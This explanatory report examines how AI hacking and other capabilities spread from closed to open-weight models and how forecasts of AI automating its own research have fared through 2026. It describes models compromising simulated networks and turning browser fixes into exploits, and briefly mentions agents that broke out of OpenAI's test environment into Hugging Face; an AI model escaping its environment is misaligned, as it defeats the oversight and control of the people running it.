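The first row of the table is close to a real case. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind the leading models, which could therefore handle tasks roughly twice as long.

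AISI's estimates suggest that the capability gap between leading and open models can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking capability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With the older doubling time, the 2025 lag of 6–10 months made the leaders 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable as open models. With the newer one, a lag of 4–7 months makes them 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable. This comparison is rough because AISI based its lags on success rates and its doubling times on the length of tasks. The newer doubling time also covers most of 2025, so part of the change is a correction to the older estimate.

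In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Moonshot's July model was six months behind the leading closed models, a smaller gap than earlier Chinese models had. But he added that "the months are denser now", apparently meaning that more progress happens in each month.

### Prices and everyday use

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models by their price per task, using hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use advertised prices, which a company can set below its own costs to win customers.

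Most individuals and small firms lack the hardware to run the largest open models, so they have to rent access to them, as they do with closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

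Developers who can choose freely have adopted open models quickly. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights. But closed models accounted for 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Although the periods differ, open models' low prices alone could explain both their heavy use and their small share of revenue. Mozilla, which also surveyed about 1,400 developers, thinks they decide for each job whether to pay for a closed model.

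Even developers do not always use a model that scores well on benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, released a year and a half later, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By their account, useful open models arrived much later than R1's scores suggested.

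OpenRouter's customers are programmers who can switch models by changing a line of code. A hospital or a bank has to test a system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so the marketplace figures are weak evidence of how fast such organisations adopt AI.

### How capabilities reach other developers

Published research is the most open route. One laboratory describes a method, and others write their own version, test it on small models and include it in their next large training run. They don't have to invent the method, but they still have to make it work. In Epoch AI's test of research agents, even the models that had probably seen the self-distillation paper fell short of its results.

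Rivals can also learn from a model whose developer publishes no method, because the model's existence shows that the approach works. OpenAI kept the training of its first reasoning model, o1, largely secret. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after the first proprietary model with the same score.

Capabilities spread fastest through released weights, because the recipient gets a finished model and can start changing it the same day. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that further training produced every gain. GLM-5.3 appeared about two months after GLM-5.2 and became the best open-weight model at hacking on Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so other developers could have started from the same place, though without Z.ai's data and methods.

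Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A developer might proceed as follows:

1. Write a large set of problems, such as 100,000 programming exercises.
2. Have the stronger model, the teacher, answer each one several times.
3. Discard the bad answers, for example by running the code.
4. Train the weaker model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

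In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's solutions that it could not have found itself, and its developer avoids much of the cost of discovering them. Distillation works best where the developer can check answers automatically, and the student learns only what the teacher's answers contain. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains part of Kimi K3's performance but nowhere near all of it, since many of the model's gains come from its size. He also expects Kimi K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

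Uneven copying of skills from closed models may help explain why open models lag further behind in hacking than in other areas. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason the model is weak at exploiting software flaws. This could be because public closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their outputs has few examples to learn from.

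People who change jobs bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed and which settings keep a large training run stable. This can save a rival months of work, but these transfers have no release date, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other routes.

Cheaper computing then lets more people use a capability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Developers achieve this partly by training small models on far more text. Among open-weight models, training data per active parameter has roughly tripled every year since 2022. The extra data makes training cost more but produces a model that is cheap to run, which is worthwhile if enough people use it.

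### What slows the spread

Withholding a model prevents others from distilling it and delays when they can study what it does. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI also offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, only to vetted experts at first. But withholding does not stop a rival from making the same advance independently. According to The Decoder, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which developers could use from April 23, was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. AISI saw this skill as a by-product of general gains in reasoning, programming and autonomy. Any company that makes similar gains can therefore expect to get it too.

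Governments can also delay a release, but usually only if the developer keeps control of the model. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but it reportedly did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

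The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to train large models, run many experiments and serve customers. Developers who are following others can partly compensate for having fewer chips because they know which methods work. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index.

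Controls on chips could matter more if AI does a growing share of AI research. Developers would then need chips to run research agents as well as to train models, and published methods or distilled answers cannot replace the agents' work. A trailing developer with too few chips could still copy old results about as fast but would produce fewer new ones. Mowshowitz also doubts that Moonshot can soon repeat the increase in size that helped Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

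Developers can hinder distillation by forbidding it in their terms of service, banning accounts that send suspicious volumes of requests, and showing users a model's answers without its full reasoning. These measures limit how much or how well a student model can learn. They work less well if customers resell their access, because the developer cannot see who is asking. The developer also has to let paying customers ask difficult questions, and their requests can look much like those of someone building a training set.

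### Hacking skill from April to December 2026

Hacking is the best-documented case of a capability spreading in 2026, because AISI tested closed and open models on the same simulated networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July, after the releases of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, four publicly available closed models had completed it.

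Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts that month, while the strongest closed model succeeded in six or seven. If a single success is enough, an open-weight developer had matched the April result in about three months. It had not matched the reliability. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. The gap was larger on a test based on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, where the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

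Open models could soon be used to attack real software. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. In such cases, the faster AI capabilities spread, the less time defenders have to get fixes to users.

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining ordinary security-testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into organisations' systems or put services out of action. The attackers were much faster at finding old weaknesses, including weak passwords and systems that anyone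 could reach from the internet, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They used no new vulnerabilities.

The attacks needed less skill than Mythos Preview has, so they don't show that its skill reached criminals within seven months. Older models might have been good enough once free tools made them convenient to use. The NCSC's account also doesn't break the attacks down by model, so it doesn't show when any particular capability spread. Resold access is a separate matter, because it lets more people use a closed model even if no other developer has matched it.

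On December 1, AISI published results from a harder simulated network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

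The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave both Astra models more initial access than intended. The network had no defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test in which the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but none in the top category.

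The leading closed models therefore went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about eight months. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of extrapolation because it measured the lag before open models had tried to match April's unusually large advances. Nobody yet knows whether open models will reproduce later advances as quickly.

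### Whether people and organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, but argue that society will change at the speed of people and organisations. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. The three researchers see such bottlenecks as problems to work on, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations, rather than as a reason to expect little from AI.

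*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns them into products, adoption, when people or organisations decide to use those products, and diffusion, the wider process by which use spreads through the economy. It argues that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in society. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades.

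The NCSC's experience supports them on defence. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report attributes much of the damage to years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which many cannot do.

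Attackers face fewer of these limits. They need no approval from a regulator, and they lose little when an attempt fails. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Slow organisations can therefore delay the benefits of AI more than the harm, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence.

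AI companies may also avoid much of the limit on how fast capabilities spread. They often use their own models before anyone else can, and they don't need an outside customer's approval. In little more than a year, for example, Anthropic went from writing nearly all its code by hand to having Claude write most of it. A new training method needs no clinical trial, and the company can usually measure the result within days or weeks. So recursive improvement could continue inside a few companies while hospitals, banks and governments hardly change how they work.

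This reply weakens the argument from slow adoption but does not show that AI research will accelerate. People still had a part in most code changes at Google DeepMind in October, so some of the organisational limit remains. AI companies also depend on chip factories, power suppliers and builders, which cannot reorganise as quickly as a software team. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which gives them a separate reason for doubt. They plan to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, because success would be an early sign that their view of progress was wrong.

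## What forecasters predict and how earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years think AI will first master AI research, then use that skill to become better than people at everything else. The forecast about narrow systems has these steps in the same order, but most of these forecasters expect general models to do the research, not a collection of specialists. They have moved their predicted dates by several years since 2025, first later and then much earlier.

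### The milestones of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might go from writing code to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, to produce the scenario. It has four milestones, and the first three require skill only at AI R&D:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research (people alone = 1) |
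|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding at an AI company, as well as its best engineer but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of AI research, to the same standard | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | Around the end of 2027 | 2,000 |

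Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated each gap in two steps. They first judged how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help. A superhuman coder mainly lacks the judgement to choose good experiments, so the first gap depends on how hard that is to acquire. For the next gap, they used the difference between a typical researcher and the best one as a measuring stick. They then divided by the speed-up from AI:

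time = human-only time / average speed-up

Suppose people would need four years to turn the coder into the researcher. If the speed-up rises steadily from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, it averages about 10, and the work takes about five months. If people would need 12 years and the speed-up were half as large, the work would take almost two and a half years. Nobody has observed either the time people would need or the speed-up, so the later dates in the scenario are much less certain than the earlier ones.

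The title also misled some readers about what the writers believed. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030.

### How the dates moved

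Eli Lifland, a co-writer, had a median forecast for AGI of 2031 when the scenario came out. He moved his forecast to 2033 that July, after corrections to the group's model. A new model in December, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

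In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the later dates proved the scenario had never rested on sound analysis. He pointed out that even Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, now doubted AGI would arrive this decade. In February 2026, the group behind the scenario compared it with events and found that AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the expected pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

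The predicted dates soon started to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

By August, the group had also found a new way to estimate that date. It had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI increases engineers' productivity. They assume that the gain above normal output doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers three times as productive, the gain is 2. If that gain doubles every six months, it reaches 8 after a year, and engineers are nine times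 as productive. The new method made little difference to the group's dates, which got slightly earlier.

### The forecast of November 2026

On November 10, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They now define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

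Their main evidence was METR's estimate, made after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, that progress there had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

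These two figures give the part of the speed-up that comes from AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's wider range (1.3 times) and 2.6 at the high end (3 times).

The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
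|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
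| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from the same company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just made a large error. In August, Kokotajlo's version of it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures would therefore have matched METR's estimate, and the February date comes from futures like those. If the acceleration has a cause that the model leaves out, those futures match it only by coincidence and are a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. The estimated dates became later when they also required the simulated futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

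The argument is weakest on research judgement. The public models that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at it, and a company cannot replace its researchers with AI until models improve. Anthropic's internal models may be much better, but outsiders cannot test them or see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence could have helped competitors speed up their research. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

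Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved up its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He explained why in a lecture series, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

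### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His main reason is that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the dates. A tenfold increase in research productivity takes about 13 months if productivity doubles every four months, but more than two years if it doubles every eight.

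Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the probability of this at about 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for more precise definitions and for intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

Marcus expects no AGI in 2027 and probably none this decade. He calls the reasoning behind *AI 2027* thin, and argues that such scenarios help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent. The possible benefit to AI companies is a reason to examine the scenario carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the dates are right. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. That forecast is about adoption, so it is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

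Mother Jones reports that most of the AI safety community still thinks the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys give much later dates. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued without disruption. The survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

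AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In the first survey, in 2016, 29% of those who answered thought this argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and the other half thought it unlikely. This question addresses the claim about recursive improvement more directly than a forecast date for AGI does, though it doesn't specify whether the AI doing the research is narrow or general.

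Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expect, on average, that 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that events most closely resemble a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. Readers took this figure as the chance of the scenario, but an expert who was sure that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario could still answer 23%. After criticism, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

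### Forecasts in which groups of systems come first

Alexey Turchin and Aaron Vanzyl both expect some kind of organisation to become powerful before a single general machine does. Turchin's *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021) describes "self-improving organizations", in which people still take part, as a step towards self-improving AI. A company whose staff use AI to build better AI would fit this description, and the leading AI companies now work this way.

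Turchin does not date that step separately, but he gives a 10% chance that some kind of dangerous AI will arrive before 2030. He includes AI that is not general, such as a system that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and he also counts a government that combines AI with surveillance and nuclear weapons. He argues that safety planners need the earliest plausible date rather than the median, just as engineers need to know how soon a bridge might collapse.

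The trends he cites in hardware and neural networks did continue. He also relies on growth curves that supposedly converge around 2030, and on the argument that people alive now are probably near the end of the history of AI research. Both are much weaker evidence, because neither includes a cause that would make AI arrive then.

Turchin acknowledged in 2021 that some of the earliest predictions had already failed. He cites Shakirov, who noticed in 2016 that image-recognition errors were halving every year and estimated that AGI could appear between 2021 and 2026. Errors then fell more slowly, and better image recognition did not produce AGI. Turchin's own forecast remains open until 2030, and a single outcome could not show whether 10% was the right number.

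Vanzyl's *AI Superorganisms*, written in April 2025, has much more specific dates:

| Predicted period | Prediction | Events up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | People arrange agents into company-like teams and supervise them closely | Broadly right, but the teams became common later |
| August 2025–early 2026 | Large swarms of agents reorganise themselves with little supervision and outperform the teams | No known swarm of this kind has taken over from supervised teams |
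| Early 2026–early 2027 | Swarms owned by different companies cooperate, specialise and compete for computing power | Agents can exchange tasks through shared standards, but people still run the companies and control the hardware |
| Early 2027 | AI has more influence than humanity over civilisation | Still to come, but the earlier stages have not happened on schedule |

The closest real case to an unsupervised swarm is probably the group of agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face, but the group did not grow into anything lasting.

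Vanzyl also expected closed models from cautious companies to fall behind swarms built from open ones, because the swarms would learn from unrestricted contact with the internet. But closed models still lead open ones by some months. He thought better arrangements of agents would matter about as much as better models, but the models improved greatly. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents also tend to lose their advantage once a single agent can do a task fairly well.

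Vanzyl's last prediction would be hard to check because he defines the end point as when the collective effective intelligence of all AI exceeds that of humanity. One reader objected that nobody can measure this and suggested comparing AI's influence on the future with people's instead. Influence is closer to what matters, but it has no agreed measure either.

### Older predictions and their results

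In 2018, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 979 technologists, researchers and business leaders whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030. About 63% said yes. The organisers invited people they considered knowledgeable, who chose whether to reply, so the percentages describe only those who answered. There is also no agreed way to decide whether AI has left most people better off. Elon University's 2023 survey of experts about 2040 has the same problems, and its forecasts cannot be checked until a decade later.

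In his 2023 takeoff model, Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. His central estimate was about three years. Nobody has established whether AI has passed the 20% mark, or when. Figures on how much people use AI cannot settle this, because Davidson counted tasks that AI could do, whether or not anybody used it for them.

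Short-term forecasts are easier to score. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared many of them with events, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
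| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

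Todd was more optimistic than most about the two tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected the progress these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

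The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

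Researchers also underestimated AI's ability to work on other AI systems. In the 2023 survey, they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. GPT-5.6 Sol did this for a commercial product in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt more recently expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

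Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so early scores make a model look further from success than it is.

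These results favour people who expected fast progress, but mostly on tests with clear scores, where AI has improved fastest. They give less support to predictions about research judgement or about AI that can do everything. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Overall, *AI 2027* has done well for such a detailed scenario. By August, its writers judged that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the story, which placed the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. If that pace held, the coder would arrive between May and the end of 2027. At the two-thirds pace of the February assessment, it would arrive in early 2028.

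Kokotajlo had also written a year-by-year forecast in 2021, called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander calls it a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his judgement is not independent, but the forecast impressed OpenAI enough that it hired Kokotajlo.

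### Why the forecasts differ so much

In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify several reasons why forecasts differ. They find that much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions. In the 2023 survey, the median dates for two similar-sounding milestones were 69 years apart: 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

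Some of that gap may reflect the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which may happen at very different times. Forecasts can also shift by 10 to 15 years depending on whether forecasters are asked for the probability of an event by a certain year or for the year in which it reaches a certain probability.

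People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. One reason is that few long-term forecasts have resolved. A weather forecaster who says 70% on 100 days can check whether it rained on about 70 of them. Nobody can check forecasts of AGI this way, because it will arrive at most once, and forecasters may disagree about whether it has. Todd's results show who predicted benchmarks well, but someone could be good at that and bad at predicting what happens after AI takes over research.

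The AI Futures Project's forecast can be tested sooner than most, but the result may be unclear. The forecast assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down, so if they do in 2027, the absence of a superhuman researcher would not count against it. The milestone is also hard to observe because it depends on whether a company would rather give up its human researchers or its AI, a choice no company has to make. Sarma and colleagues propose more observable signs that long timelines need revision, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. AI companies could measure the second, but Sarma and colleagues warn that competition may discourage them from sharing the results.
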